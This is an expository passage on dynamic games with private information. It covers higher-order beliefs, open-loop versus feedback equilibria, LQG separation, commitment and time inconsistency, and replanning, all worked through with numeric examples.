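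The problem gets harder if the firms' actions change demand. To filter its readings, firm 1 must then predict firm 2's actions. Those actions depend on firm 2's filter, which in turn requires predicting firm 1's actions. Strategies and beliefs again depend on each other, and the list of beliefs now keeps growing.

Townsend kept the list finite by assuming that past shocks become public after a fixed number of periods. In 1991 Thomas Sargent instead had firms forecast with time-series equations of limited length. In equilibrium, those equations have to match the behaviour that results when every firm uses them. In 2005 Joseph Pearlman and Sargent returned to one of Townsend's models and found that the regress never starts there, because prices reveal enough for all the firms to make the same forecast. The same would happen in the example above if each firm could see the other's estimate at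 every date. The first estimate would reveal the first reading, the second would then reveal the second, and both firms would know all the readings.

So whether the regress arises depends on what players can learn from what they see. When their beliefs stay private, a model is solvable only if something stops the list from growing.

### Firms that watch the same price

In the market that Bonatti and colleagues studied, each firm takes its own output into account when it interprets the price. Its rivals can't see that output, so its belief about their costs is private. If firms act on these beliefs, each must also form beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on. This regress stops because every firm sees the same price and its only other information is its own cost.

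A one-date version with two firms shows how. Measure each firm's cost from its average value, and let the two costs, c1 and c2, be independent with variance 1. Each firm makes one unit less for every extra unit of cost, so the price is higher than average by

y = c1 + c2 + noise

where the noise also has variance 1. An outsider who sees only the price estimates the firms' average cost as π = y/3. Firm 1 can first subtract its own cost, so it estimates c2 as (y − c1)/2, which equals 1.5π − 0.5 × c1. By the same formula, firm 2 estimates c1 as 1.5π − 0.5 × c2. Firm 1 doesn't know c2, but it can put its own estimate into this formula, and the result is 0.75π + 0.25 × c1. Every further belief about a belief is also a combination of π and c1, so firm 1 never needs a third number.

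Bonatti and colleagues proved that this works at every date and for any number of firms, as long as they all use the same linear strategy. The weights on the two numbers change over time. A firm that deviates needs a third number to track how much its unexpected output has biased the public estimate.

To find an equilibrium, Bonatti and colleagues had to solve equations with conditions at both ends of the game. The uncertainty about costs is given at the first date, while the firms' behaviour is determined at the last date, when there is nobody left to influence. Such equations may have no solution. They proved that one exists if the incentive to signal is not too strong. Their condition is stricter than necessary, but they found that no linear Markov equilibrium exists when the incentive is strong enough. This does not rule out other kinds of equilibrium, which would involve beliefs that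 the Kalman filter can't handle.

When an equilibrium exists, the weight that each firm puts on its own cost is largest in the middle of the game. Learning raises the weight because high-cost firms cut back more when they expect better-informed rivals to compete harder. The weight falls as the incentive to signal fades. Low-cost firms therefore gain the most from their advantage in the middle of the game, and expected industry profits during that period can be higher than if all costs were public.

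Bonatti and colleagues compared their model with a study of a newly deregulated British electricity market, where prices started low, rose, and eventually settled. The model also predicts low prices that rise as firms learn. It is unlikely to produce a later period of falling prices in that market, but with only one market to look at, the fall could be due to chance. The study instead attributed the pattern to firms gradually learning how to play a game with known costs.

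### A sender who can't see what the receiver saw

The regress is harder to stop when players do not all see the same signals. In Cisternas and Kolb's (2021) *Signaling with Private Monitoring*, a sender knows its type, a number θ, and a receiver privately sees a noisy signal of the sender's actions. The sender sees only a noisy public signal of the receiver's actions, so it has to form a belief about the receiver's belief.

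The sender's belief about the receiver's estimate depends on what the sender has done. Suppose θ has mean 0 and variance 1, the sender's action equals θ, and the receiver sees it with noise of variance 1. The receiver's estimate of θ is half of what it sees. A sender with θ = 2 expects that estimate to be 1, and a sender with θ = 4 expects it to be 2. If the receiver's signal were public, both types would know the estimate exactly and agree about it.

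In this example, the sender's belief about the receiver's belief is θ/2. Cisternas and Kolb proved that, in their full model, this belief is always a weighted average of θ and an estimate of θ that anyone can make from the public signal. The receiver therefore only has to estimate θ to work out what the sender expects, and the analysis needs no further layer of beliefs.

This formula holds only if the sender follows its equilibrium strategy. If a sender with θ = 2 played 3 instead, it would expect the receiver's estimate to be 1.5, not 1. The receiver could not detect the change and would go on using the formula. To judge whether deviating would benefit it, the sender must therefore treat its belief about the receiver's belief as a separate state variable that its own actions affect.

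This state variable also changes how much the sender reveals. In one of their applications, a leader wants to match both the circumstances θ, which only the leader knows, and a follower's action, while the follower tries to match the leader. Leaders who face a higher θ take higher actions, expect their followers to have noticed, and so raise their actions further. The follower learns more than if the leader could see the follower's belief, but the team performs worse because the two coordinate less well along the way.

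In another application, a politician with a private bias wants to seem unbiased at the end of the game. A strongly biased politician expects to have already revealed more of the bias and corrects for this more strongly, so politicians with different biases behave more alike. Not knowing their reputation makes it harder for politicians to manage, but it can also lead them to reveal less, and Cisternas and Kolb show that they can be better off not knowing.

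They prove that a linear equilibrium exists for games up to a certain length, which is shorter when the receiver starts out more uncertain about θ. Longer games may also have one, but the proof does not cover them. In their main model, the receiver ignores the future, which makes its best action easy to compute. The same equilibria arise with a patient receiver whose only task is to make accurate predictions.

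## Why does open-loop play remove signaling and leave each player a single-controller problem?

Signaling occurs when a player's action changes what others observe, and so changes their beliefs, their actions, and the player's own cost. In open-loop play, the others' actions don't respond to anything the player can change, so the player can treat them as an external process and solve a single-controller problem.

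### The argument step by step

Suppose several players affect a shared state, and everyone except player 1 follows a shock-adapted open-loop strategy. Their actions then depend only on the date, outside shocks, and private signals that player 1 cannot influence. For any given outcome of the shocks and signals, player 1 cannot change the others' actions.

The others may still learn from watching player 1. If player 1 is a firm with a large output, they may correctly conclude that its costs are low. But their strategies don't use this conclusion, so it cannot affect player 1's cost. Player 1 therefore gains nothing by changing its actions to hide or reveal what it knows.

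Under open-loop play, player 1 takes the distribution of the other players' random sequence of actions as given. In the state equation x(t+1) = f(x(t), u1(t), u2(t), w(t)), the action u2 then plays the same role as the shock w. Player 1 also remembers everything it has seen and done, and no other player reacts to its actions, so it has a single-controller problem.

Under open-loop play, the only thing player 1 needs to know about the other players is the distribution of their actions. Under closed-loop play, those actions can change in response to what player 1 does, even though each player's strategy in a Nash equilibrium is a best reply to fixed strategies of the others. For example, if player 2 follows the rule b = λy in the θ game, player 1 controls b through y. Player 2 chose λ by working out what y means, which depends on player 1's strategy, so player 1's problem contains a number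 that depends on how player 2 expects player 1 to solve it.

Player 1 has a single-controller problem whenever the others' plans are fixed, even if player 1 watches the state and responds to it. But if player 1 does respond to the state, the others can influence player 1's actions by moving it. All the players have single-controller problems only if they all play open-loop.

### Beliefs that do not depend on the strategy

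Player 1 may not know the current state or the signals behind the others' actions. Let b be its belief about both. It can solve its problem backwards from the last date with the dynamic programming equation

V_t(b) = min over u of E[ c(x, u, v) + V_{t+1}(b′) ]

where V_t(b) is the lowest expected cost from date t onwards, c is the cost at date t, v stands for the others' actions, and b′ is the belief after the next reading. Bayes' rule gives b′ from b, the action u and the reading.

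Take the earlier example in which x starts at 6, each move adds to x, and the cost is u(1)² + u(2)² + x(3)². A shock with variance 4 hits x after the first move. Suppose this shock is Gaussian and is really another player's response to a private weather report. Player 1 reads x(2) on a gauge whose error also has variance 4, which gives it an estimate m with an error variance of 2. Its best second move is −m/2, and its remaining cost is m²/2 + 2. Before the reading, m has a mean of 6 + u and a variance of 2, so the expected total cost of a first move u is

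u² + (6 + u)²/2 + 1 + 2

This cost is lowest at u = −2, where it equals 15. That is between the earlier costs of 14 with an exact reading and 16 with no reading. The result would be the same if the shock came from the weather.

Player 1's belief depends on its moves but not on the strategy that produced them. After a move of −2, it predicts that x(2) will be 4. If the gauge then reads 6, player 1's estimate is 5, whether the −2 came from the rule "always play −2", from the rule "play −x/3" or from a coin toss. If it had moved by −3 instead, the prediction would be 3, the same shock and gauge error would give a reading of 5, and the estimate would be 4.

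In general, the probabilities of player 1's own actions cancel when it updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The update compares how likely player 1's whole history would be under each possible value of the hidden quantities, and one factor in that likelihood is the probability of the actions it took. Player 1 chose those actions using only what it had seen, so this factor is the same for every hidden value.

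The factor does not cancel when a player interprets somebody else's actions. In the earlier example with two firms, firm 1 chose a large output with probability 1 if its cost was low and with probability ¼ if its cost was high. These two factors differed because firm 1 knew its own cost, so firm 2's belief about that cost depended on firm 1's strategy.

The cancellation also holds when opponents do not play open-loop. *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others* (Babichenko, 2026) studies LQG games in which players' actions affect what others learn. In these games, a player who deviates does not change the surprises in its own readings, because it knows its own action and accounts for it. The deviation does change the readings of its rivals, who don't know about it and interpret what they see as before. Under open-loop play, this does not affect the rivals' actions, because those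 actions don't depend on their readings.

### Estimation and control as separate problems

By the separation principle, the single-controller LQG problem splits into two parts that an engineer can solve independently. The estimator turns noisy readings into an estimate of the state, and the control gain turns that estimate into an action.

Guan, Shames and Summers (2025), in *Best Response Convergence for Zero-sum Stochastic Dynamic Games*, give the equations for a player whose opponent always plays zero. Suppose the state is a single number that moves by x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where w has variance 1. The player's gauge has an error of variance S, and its cost at each date is x² + R × u². In the long run, the player needs two numbers:

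Σ = 1 + SΣ/(S + Σ)

P = 1 + RP/(R + P)

Σ is the variance of the error in the player's prediction of x, and P measures how costly it is for x to differ from zero. The first equation includes the noise but doesn't depend on the cost of effort, while the second includes that cost but doesn't depend on the gauge error. After each reading, the player moves its prediction towards the reading by a fraction Σ/(S + Σ) of the gap between them. Its action is −P/(R + P) times the prediction. The average cost per date in this example is P + Σ.

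| Gauge error S | Effort cost R | Estimator's step | Control gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | ½ | −½ | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | ½ | −⅓ | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | ⅓ | −½ | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | ⅓ | −⅓ | 6 |

A worse gauge changes only the estimator, and a higher penalty on effort changes only the control gain. If the opponent followed a known plan other than zero, the player would add the plan's effect to its prediction and offset it in its actions, but the estimator and control gains would stay the same.

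Against an opponent who always plays zero, a player has to track only the state. If the opponent then chooses its best reply to this player, it has to track both the state and the player's estimate of it. This is because the opponent can move the state, the estimate follows the state, and the player acts on the estimate. When the player replies in turn, it has to track three quantities. Guan and colleagues show that each reply is still an LQG control problem, but the number of quantities to track grows with every round.

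Separation can also fail outright when players learn from one another. In Babichenko's two-player example, more precise readings change how quickly rivals update their estimates, and so how much a player can gain by influencing them. Precision therefore affects the players' average actions as well as the accuracy of their estimates.

### What remains of the game

Although no player influences another, each still has to forecast what the others will do, and in equilibrium the forecasts must be right. An open-loop equilibrium therefore consists of one single-controller problem per player, linked by a fixed point. Each player's plan is optimal given the distribution of the others' actions, and the plans together produce those distributions.

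In the three-move game, if U expects V to move by v, U's best plan is to play −(28 + v)/3 at both dates. If V expects U's two moves to add up to u, V's best move is −(28 + u)/2. Both conditions hold only when every move is −7.

Private signals complicate this only slightly. Suppose two players want to offset an unknown disturbance d, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Each player i has a private reading r of d, with an independent error of variance 1, and chooses one action ui to minimise the average of (d + u1 + u2)² + ui². Neither player can change the other's reading.

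If player 2 plays −c × r2, player 1 has to forecast both d and r2. Its best guess of each is r1/2. Its best action is then −c′ × r1, with

c′ = ¼ − c/4

The same holds for player 2, so in equilibrium both use c = 1/5. If player 1 expects player 2 to ignore its own reading, player 1 uses c = 1/4. Player 2's best reply is then 3/16, and player 1's best reply to that is about 0.203, so repeated replies quickly approach 1/5.

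Player 1 still has to forecast player 2's reading, and over many dates it may have to track a long list of such forecasts. The problem is easier because the relation between the two readings is given in advance, so r1/2 remains the best guess of r2 however the players act.

The fixed point may still not exist. The earlier zero-sum game with γ = ¾ had no open-loop equilibrium, even though no player had private information.

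### The hidden number under open-loop play

In the θ game, player 2 normally guesses θ from y, a noisy reading of player 1's action a. Because a affects y, an open-loop player 2 cannot use y and must choose a constant guess b.

When b is a constant, the second term of player 1's cost, (a − θ)² + 2kθb, does not depend on a, so player 1 plays a = θ. Player 2's best constant is the average value of θ, which is 0. For every k and every noise variance s, this is the only open-loop equilibrium. The game with responsive play had three equilibria when k = 0.2 and s = 0.01.

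| Play, with k = 0.2 and s = 0.01 | Player 1's action | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | θ | 0 | 1 |
| Responsive, most revealing | 0.732 × θ | 0.465 | 0.018 |
| Responsive, middle | 0.2 × θ | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| Responsive, least revealing | 0.068 × θ | 0.995 | 0.682 |

Player 1's action reveals more about θ in the open-loop equilibrium than in any of the others. Player 1 has no reason to hide θ because player 2 doesn't use y, and the noise is so small that y reveals θ almost completely. Player 2 could cut its cost from 1 to about 0.01 by abandoning its plan and using y.

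Player 2 can have some information about θ without bringing signaling back. Suppose it also sees z, which is θ plus independent noise of variance 1. Its best guess of θ is z/2, which lowers its cost to ½ and raises player 1's cost to k, or 0.2. Player 1 would prefer player 2 to know less, but it still plays a = θ because its actions don't change z.

### Acting to learn

A player with a single-controller problem may still choose an action to gain information. Suppose again that x starts at 6 and the cost is u(1)² + u(2)² + x(3)², but the player doesn't know whether an action u moves x by +u or −u. The two signs are equally likely, and the sign is the same at both dates. Actions are whole numbers, and the player sees x exactly.

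If the player does nothing at the first date, it still doesn't know the direction at the second, when any move is as likely to hurt as to help. It therefore does nothing again, and the cost is 36. If it tries one unit at the first date, x goes to 7 or 5, which reveals the direction. The best remaining cost is 25 from 7 and 13 from 5, so the average, including the cost of the trial, is 1 + 19 = 20. The trial unit does not bring x closer to zero on average, so its whole benefit comes from what the player learns.

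Around 1960, Alexander Feldbaum named this dual control, because one action both steers the system and provides information about it. The player uses that information in its own later decisions, whereas a signal works by changing what somebody else believes and does. The player's belief in the example also depends only on the action, since a trial of one unit reveals the direction whatever strategy led the player to try it.

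In the LQG problems above, the player has no reason to experiment. Its actions shift the state by a known amount, so Σ is the same whatever it does. Dual control becomes useful when an action can make the estimate more accurate, as when the player doesn't know how strongly its control affects the state.

### Signals that nobody can move

Open-loop play removes signaling by restricting the strategies players use, but sometimes the information structure itself removes it. If each player sees only signals that no other player's action can affect, such as weather reports, every available strategy is a shock-adapted open-loop strategy. Babichenko isolates the effect of signaling in one term of the equilibrium equations and proves that this term is zero if a player's deviation leaves the rivals' signals unchanged.

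### When everything soon becomes public

Signaling can also be absent when players respond to each other's actions. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) gives a condition based on common information, which is what all players know at a given date and know that all know. The condition requires that an outsider with only this information would hold the same belief about the state and each player's private information, whatever strategies the players have used.

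| What the players know | Why the outsider's belief doesn't depend on strategies |
|---|---|
| Everyone sees all observations and actions | No player knows anything that the outsider doesn't |
| All observations and actions become public one date later | An action reveals only what is about to become public |
| Observations of a state that nobody controls become public after any delay, but actions don't | Actions change neither the state nor the public information |
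| Everyone sees a public state and all past actions, and each player has a private condition that is drawn anew at each date | By the time others see the action, the condition behind it no longer matters |

Nayyar and colleagues work through an example of the second case. The state starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and both players' actions affect how it changes between the two dates. Player 1 sees the state exactly, while player 2's reading is wrong a third of the time. In the equilibrium they find, player 1's first action is 1 if the state is 0, and 0 if the state is 1. This reveals the state, but player 2 will learn the first state before the second date anyway, so player 1 doesn't have to consider what its action reveals.

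A delay of two dates is enough to break the condition, because an outsider then doesn't know the players' latest actions, which have already changed the state. To predict those actions, the outsider needs to know their strategies.

When the condition holds, the players can work backwards from the last date. At each date, the outsider's belief serves as the state, and the players solve a one-shot game in which each knows only its own private information. As Ouyang and colleagues point out, one can work out the beliefs first and then find the strategies, rather than solving for both together.

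This simplifies the game less than open-loop play does. Players still react to the state and to each other's past actions, so the extra term in the shadow price remains and there is still a game to solve at each date. *Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues, 2014) extends the method to linear systems with Gaussian noise. The variances of the outsider's belief then follow a fixed formula, as in the Kalman filter, and exactly one equilibrium of this kind exists under certain conditions on quadratic costs. But the paper also gives a two-stage example with a continuum of other Nash equilibria, which the method doesn't find.

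### When later players know what earlier players knew

Ho and Chu's 1972 result on linear rules applies when information is partially nested, meaning that any player whose observations depend on another's action also knows what the other knew. The later player can then work out the earlier one's action and remove its effect from the observation.

Suppose two players share the cost u1² + u2² + (d + u1 + u2)², where d again has mean 0 and variance 1. Player 1 reads d with an error of variance 1 and moves first. Player 2 sees player 1's reading and takes its own reading of d + u1, with another error of variance 1. Player 1's best rule is to play minus one sixth of its reading.

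Suppose player 1 reads 3 and plays −0.5, and player 2 then reads 1. Player 2 knows player 1's reading and rule, so it knows that player 1 moved by −0.5 and that its own reading would have been 1.5 without that move. From the readings 3 and 1.5, its best estimate of d is (3 + 1.5)/3 = 1.5. It therefore estimates that the current position is about 1 and plays −0.5. The corrected reading of 1.5 is the same whatever rule player 1 uses, as long as player 2 knows the rule, so player 2 learns nothing new from player 1's action. If player 2 did not know player 1's reading, player 1 could use its move to communicate it, as in Witsenhausen's problem.

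Ho and Chu's result is about teams. When players' interests differ, nested information still removes the reason to signal, but a player can jam the other's inference by secretly departing from the expected rule, so that the other corrects its reading by the wrong amount. In the earlier example of career concerns, employers know everything the worker knew when choosing how hard to work, but they don't see the effort itself, so the worker still has a motive to distort their estimate.

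### Players who take each other for noise

A player may also solve a single-controller problem because it wrongly believes that nobody is reacting. *Subjective Equilibria under Beliefs of Exogenous Uncertainty for Dynamic Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2020) studies players who affect each other only through shared quantities such as a price. Each player sees past prices but believes that an outside random process generates them. In a subjective equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal under this belief, and the price distribution each player assumes matches the one the players' strategies together produce.

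In one of their examples, energy consumers each use 0, 1 or 2 units, and the price of a unit is the average consumption. A consumer who uses u units at price p has a net cost of up − u. If the price is 1, every choice has a net cost of 0, so a consumer who takes the price as given is indifferent among them. The consumers are therefore in a subjective equilibrium without randomisation whenever average consumption is 1.

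With two consumers, one possible outcome is that one uses 2 units and the other none. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because if the first consumer cut its use to 1, the price would fall to ½ and its net cost from 0 to −½. It doesn't cut its use because it believes the price would stay at 1. The price it sees always matches its belief, so it would discover the mistake only by experimenting. With N consumers, the most that one of them could gain by changing its use is 1/N, so the mistake matters less in a large market.

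These strategies are not open-loop in the sense used so far. The players respond to past prices, which everyone's actions affect, so a player who deviated would change what the others do. Each player leaves this effect out of its calculation. Open-loop players are right to leave it out, because their actions don't influence what the others do.

The mistaken belief greatly simplifies games with private information. *Subjective Equilibria under Beliefs of Exogenous Uncertainty* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2024) considers linear-quadratic games in which each player sees its own state and the shared quantities but not the other players' states. In a Nash equilibrium, players would generally have to forecast each other's forecasts, and so on without end. In the paper's subjective equilibrium, each player's action is a constant plus a linear function of its own state and an estimate of the whole system's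 state. If the noise is Gaussian, a Kalman filter computes the estimate.

Players might also arrive at such beliefs by learning. In *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026), each player sees only the state and its own past actions, doesn't know that other players exist, and fits a model of the environment that leaves them out. In *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling* (2026), each player's model needs to match only the long-run frequencies of the signals the player sees, so it can still be wrong about what would happen if the player changed its behaviour. The paper studies whether players who learn independently reach an equilibrium when their actions have a limited effect on the environment.

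## When is an open-loop strategy not the best choice?

Open-loop play simplifies each player's problem, but a player following a fixed plan may miss something worth reacting to. The test is whether one player would gain by observing the state and responding to it while everyone else keeps to their fixed plans. That depends mainly on whether the player could have predicted what it observes.

### When nothing is random

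Without noise or private information, a player gains nothing by responding to the state if the other players follow fixed plans. Suppose player 1 uses a rule that responds to the state. The starting point, the rule and the others' plans determine every action the rule will produce, so player 1 could write down these actions in advance and follow them as a fixed plan, with the same path and the same cost. No rule can therefore cost less than the best fixed plan, which player 1 already follows in an open-loop equilibrium. A randomized rule does no better, because its expected cost is an average of the costs of fixed plans.

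The same argument applies to every player, so an open-loop equilibrium remains a Nash equilibrium when the players can observe the state.

The proof corrects a remark in Starr and Ho's *On Some Further Properties of Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (1968). The paper describes a game in which two players each choose 0 or 1 at two dates. If they fix both choices in advance, their costs in the only equilibrium are 3 and 2. If they see the state before the second choice and solve the game backwards, their costs are 4 and 4. Starr and Ho say the second solution is the only Nash equilibrium among feedback rules. But the open-loop plans, "always 1" for player 1 and "always 0" for player 2, are also feedback rules, ones that ignore the state. Neither player can gain by replacing its own rule, so they form a Nash equilibrium too.

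The open-loop strategies do not form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the state that the backward solution reaches, player 1's cost would be 3 if they stuck to 1 but only 2 if they switched to 0.

### After a deviation

An open-loop plan has the same weakness in the three-move game. Suppose U plans −7 at both dates, but V plays −4 instead of −7, which leaves x1 at 17. If U sticks to its plan, x2 is 10 and U's remaining cost is 100 + 49 = 149. If U plays −8.5 instead, its remaining cost is 144.5. In general, if x1 ends up d units away from 14, U's remaining cost is d²/2 higher under the plan than under the best response. The plan is a best reply only when d is zero, so the open-loop equilibrium is not subgame perfect.

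If everyone follows the plan, however, U arrives at 14 and still finds −7 best. Theorists call this weak time consistency. Strong time consistency requires the strategy to remain best from every state, including those the players never expected to reach. Lambertini's *Differential Games in Industrial Economics* treats strong time consistency and subgame perfection as the same property. Josa-Fombellida and Rincón-Zapatero (2018) explain that open-loop equilibria generally lack this property because the players don't have the information to play optimally at intermediate dates. The lake example is an exception.

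The weakness matters even if nobody ever deviates, because V eases off if it expects U to respond.

### When shocks hit

Suppose a random shock with mean 0 and variance σ² hits x1 before U's second move. The shock moves x1 away from 14, and the average of d² is σ², so U does worse by σ²/2 on average with a fixed plan than by responding to x1. However small the shock, U gains by dropping its fixed plan while V keeps to its own, so the open-loop equilibrium is no longer a Nash equilibrium once U can see x1.

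But V has no reason to keep its plan once it knows that U will respond. The table compares the average costs.

| Play, from x0 = 28 | U's cost | V's cost | U's cost if σ² = 100 | V's cost if σ² = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow fixed plans | 147 + σ² | 98 + σ² | 247 | 198 |
| U responds to x1, V stays at −7 | 147 + σ²/2 | 98 + σ²/4 | 197 | 123 |
| Feedback equilibrium | 192 + σ²/2 | 80 + σ²/4 | 242 | 105 |

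In the feedback equilibrium, U saves σ²/2 by responding to the shock but loses 45 because V does less. U is therefore better off than under open-loop play only if σ² exceeds 90, which means a shock with a standard deviation of about 9.5, or a third of the starting value. V is better off at any σ², and the players' total cost is lower in the feedback equilibrium once σ² exceeds 21.6.

U always gains by observing x1 when V's plan is fixed, but if σ² is below 90, U would prefer a game in which it couldn't observe x1. The test doesn't detect this because it holds V's plan fixed.

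U could avoid this trade-off if it could measure the shock directly. It would then play −7 minus half the shock. V would gain nothing by easing off, because that would not change the shock U responds to, so V would stay at −7. The second row of the table gives the costs under this shock-adapted plan. For any σ², U's cost is 45 lower than in the feedback equilibrium. U can't do this if it sees only x1, because it can't separate the shock from V's move.

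Responding to a shock also isn't always worthwhile. If heavy rain washes extra waste into the lake, each factory still does best by dumping 5 units, so it gains nothing from knowing about the rain.

### When actions carry information

In the θ game under open-loop play, player 1 plays a = θ and player 2 always guesses 0, so player 2's average cost is 1. If player 1 keeps this plan but player 2 can use y, the noisy reading of a, player 2's best guess is y/(1 + s), where s is the variance of the noise. Its average cost then falls to s/(1 + s), which is ½ when s = 1 and about 0.01 when s = 0.01.

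The gain would be largest with no noise, since player 2 could then learn θ exactly from y and would have zero cost. The earlier proof doesn't apply here because player 2 doesn't know θ and so can't predict y, even without noise.

Player 1 will adjust to player 2's new rule, as V did. When k = 0.2 and s = 0.01, player 1's best reply is to play about 0.80 × θ, and further adjustments lead to the equilibrium at 0.732 × θ. Unlike U, player 2 still benefits from observing after its opponent adjusts, and its cost stays below 1 in all three equilibria.

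Player 1 loses when player 2 responds, since its cost rises from 0 to at least 0.465, so it would benefit from stopping player 2 from looking. The players' total cost is 1 under open-loop play. When player 2 responds, the total is 0.483, 1.16 or 1.677, depending on which equilibrium they reach, so they gain together only in the first.

### Plans that the planner later wants to drop

U would be better off in the three-move game if it could commit to a plan, and better off still if it could announce the plan before V moves. V would then do half of whatever U leaves undone. U's best plan is to play −4⅔ at both dates, which makes V play −9⅓ and leaves x2 at 9⅓. U's cost is then about 131, compared with 147 in the open-loop Nash equilibrium.

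Once V has moved, though, x1 is 14 and U's best second move is −7.

| What happens | U's cost | V's cost |
|---|---|---|
| U announces −4⅔ twice and keeps to it | 131 | 174 |
| U announces it, then plays −7 after V has moved | 120 | 136 |
| V foresees the change and plays only −4⅔ | 196 | 109 |
| Feedback equilibrium, with no announcement | 192 | 80 |

Even V would welcome the change at the second date, so nobody has a reason to hold U to its announced plan. But if V expects the change, U ends up slightly worse off than if it had announced nothing. This problem, called time inconsistency, is more serious than the failure of subgame perfection in an open-loop Nash equilibrium, because U wants to drop the plan even when everything has gone as planned.

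Simaan and Cruz (1973), in *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, studied leaders and followers whose actions may depend on the state as well as the date. They illustrated the difficulties with a two-stage game with a finite number of states. A leader's best strategy at the start may no longer be best later in the game, so solving backwards from the last date does not find it.

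Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, made the problem famous in economics. In their two-period proof, a government's second-period policy directly affects the outcome in that period, and it also affects what people do in the first period because they expect it. A government that chooses again in the second period takes the first-period decisions as given, so it leaves out the effect of expectations. Its new choice matches the policy it would have chosen at the start only if expected policy doesn't change first-period decisions or if those decisions don't matter to the government's objective.

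The same two effects explain U's plan. At −4⅔, one more unit of effort at the second date would directly improve U's payoff by 9⅓ at the margin. But if V knew about it in advance, V would do half a unit less, which would lower U's payoff by 9⅓. These effects cancel before V moves, but only the direct gain remains afterwards.

Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build houses. If people knew the government would never build dams there, nobody would live there. But people know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the best policy, so they build and the government pays for the dams. Kydland and Prescott suggest a law against building. Patents raise a similar problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody use it, but inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent.

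Their main example is inflation, and a few numbers are enough to show how it works. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, is

5 + expected inflation − actual inflation

and that the government wants to minimise inflation² + unemployment². If people expect no inflation, the government can keep prices stable at a cost of 25, or surprise everyone with 2.5% inflation and cut the cost to 12.5. People who understand this will not expect zero. If they expect e, the government's best choice is (5 + e)/2, and this matches their expectation only when e is 5. Inflation is then 5%, unemployment is still 5%, and the cost is 50. A government that had no choice but to keep prices stable would do better.

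Kydland and Prescott stress that such a government is not short-sighted, since it counts all the future effects of its decisions. It does worse because nothing makes it consider how people's expectations of today's choice affected their earlier decisions. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the result is surprising because it holds even when all households are identical and have no conflicting interests. The result does not depend on uncertainty either. In a later chapter on taxes, Kydland and Prescott point out that a government that recalculates the best taxes after the first period will abandon its original plan even if nothing unexpected has happened.

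A player can therefore gain by committing to a plan, even though it gives up the chance to respond. The gain comes from changing what the other players do, and the loss depends on how much there is to respond to. With a shock of variance σ², U's expected cost is 131 + σ² under its announced plan and 192 + σ²/2 in the feedback equilibrium, so the plan is better for U as long as σ² is below about 123. U has a third option if it can commit to a rule that responds to shocks but not to V. Such a rule still needs commitment. Kydland and Prescott found that the best policy rule that responds to the state of the economy depends on the starting conditions, so a government that adopted it would later want to change it.

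Two equal players can also gain by binding themselves. In another of Starr and Ho's examples, two players play a one-shot game twice, with these costs.

| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses 0 | 0 and 5 | 4 and 4 |
| Player 1 chooses 1 | 9 and 9 | 5 and 0 |

In the only equilibrium, each player pays 4 per date, or 8 in total. At a single date, no other outcome is better for both. But if both choose 0 at one date and both choose 1 at the other, each pays only 5 in total. This requires trust, because the player whose turn it is to pay 5 could switch and pay 4 instead.

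Most of the theory assumes that a leader can stick to the strategy it announces. Zheng, Başar and Cruz (1984) describe a leader whose higher position allows it to announce a strategy in advance and enforce it. Huang and Huang (2025), in *Nonlinear Open-Loop Mean field Stackelberg Stochastic Differential Game*, still take this approach, with one leader and a large group of followers. If the leader lacks this power, a prediction based on its announced plan is doubtful from the second date onwards.

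### Replanning at every date

A common remedy is for each player to observe the state at every date, solve for the open-loop equilibrium from there, and make only the first move of that plan. Engineers call this receding-horizon control or model predictive control. *Differential Game Strategies for Social Networks with Self-Interested Individuals* (2023) uses it because people who try to sway opinion in a network react to current opinions, while a plan made at the start doesn't depend on them. *A Matlab and CasADi-based Implementation of RICE Dynamic Game* (2022) applies a receding-horizon method to a game about the climate and the economy, and points out that the players' actions then follow an underlying feedback rule.

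That rule generally differs from the one in the feedback equilibrium. In the three-move game, U and V first compute the open-loop equilibrium and both play −7. At the second date, U replans and plays −x1/2, its best move from the actual x1. This removes half of any shock, so U's cost is 147 + σ²/2, as in the second row of the earlier table on shocks. But V planned its move as if U would not react. If V realises that U will replan, it does better to play −4.2, which cuts V's cost from 98 to 88.2 when there is no shock and raises U's from 147 to about 190.

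In other games the mistake is smaller. In the earlier game without a last date, where the state moves by dx/dt = −½x + u1 + u2, players who replan at every moment play −2x. The best reply to a rival who does this is about −1.53x, but it lowers a player's cost only from 28 to about 27.6. Both players also do better when both replan than in the feedback equilibrium, where each has a cost of 30. Replanning is therefore a reasonable approximation when a player gains little by exploiting it, but this has to be checked for each game.

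Simulated car races show how much rivals' reactions can matter even when every car replans constantly. In *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames*, Rowold, Langmann and colleagues (2024) placed a car with a top speed of 30 metres per second ahead of one travelling at 40, with a gap of 50 metres between them. At every step, each car computed an open-loop equilibrium, computed a feedback equilibrium, or predicted that the other would drive straight on at constant speed. They ran 260 simulations for each combination of these methods.

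The difference was clearest when the trailing car predicted straight driving and had ten times the leading car's collision penalty. The trailing car took an average of 10.9 seconds to overtake an open-loop leader and 14.4 seconds to overtake a feedback leader. In one example, the open-loop leader let the other car past, while the feedback leader moved across to block it and forced it to brake. Blocking was also riskier, as the feedback leader collided in 6.7% of the runs and the open-loop leader in 0.4%.

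When both cars computed the same kind of equilibrium, they never collided, because each behaved as the other assumed. When the penalties were equal, an open-loop leader and a feedback follower collided in 10.6% of the runs, while a feedback leader and an open-loop follower collided in 1.9%. The authors tested only two cars on a straight piece of track, and they concluded that scenarios this simple cannot show which kind is better for racing in general.

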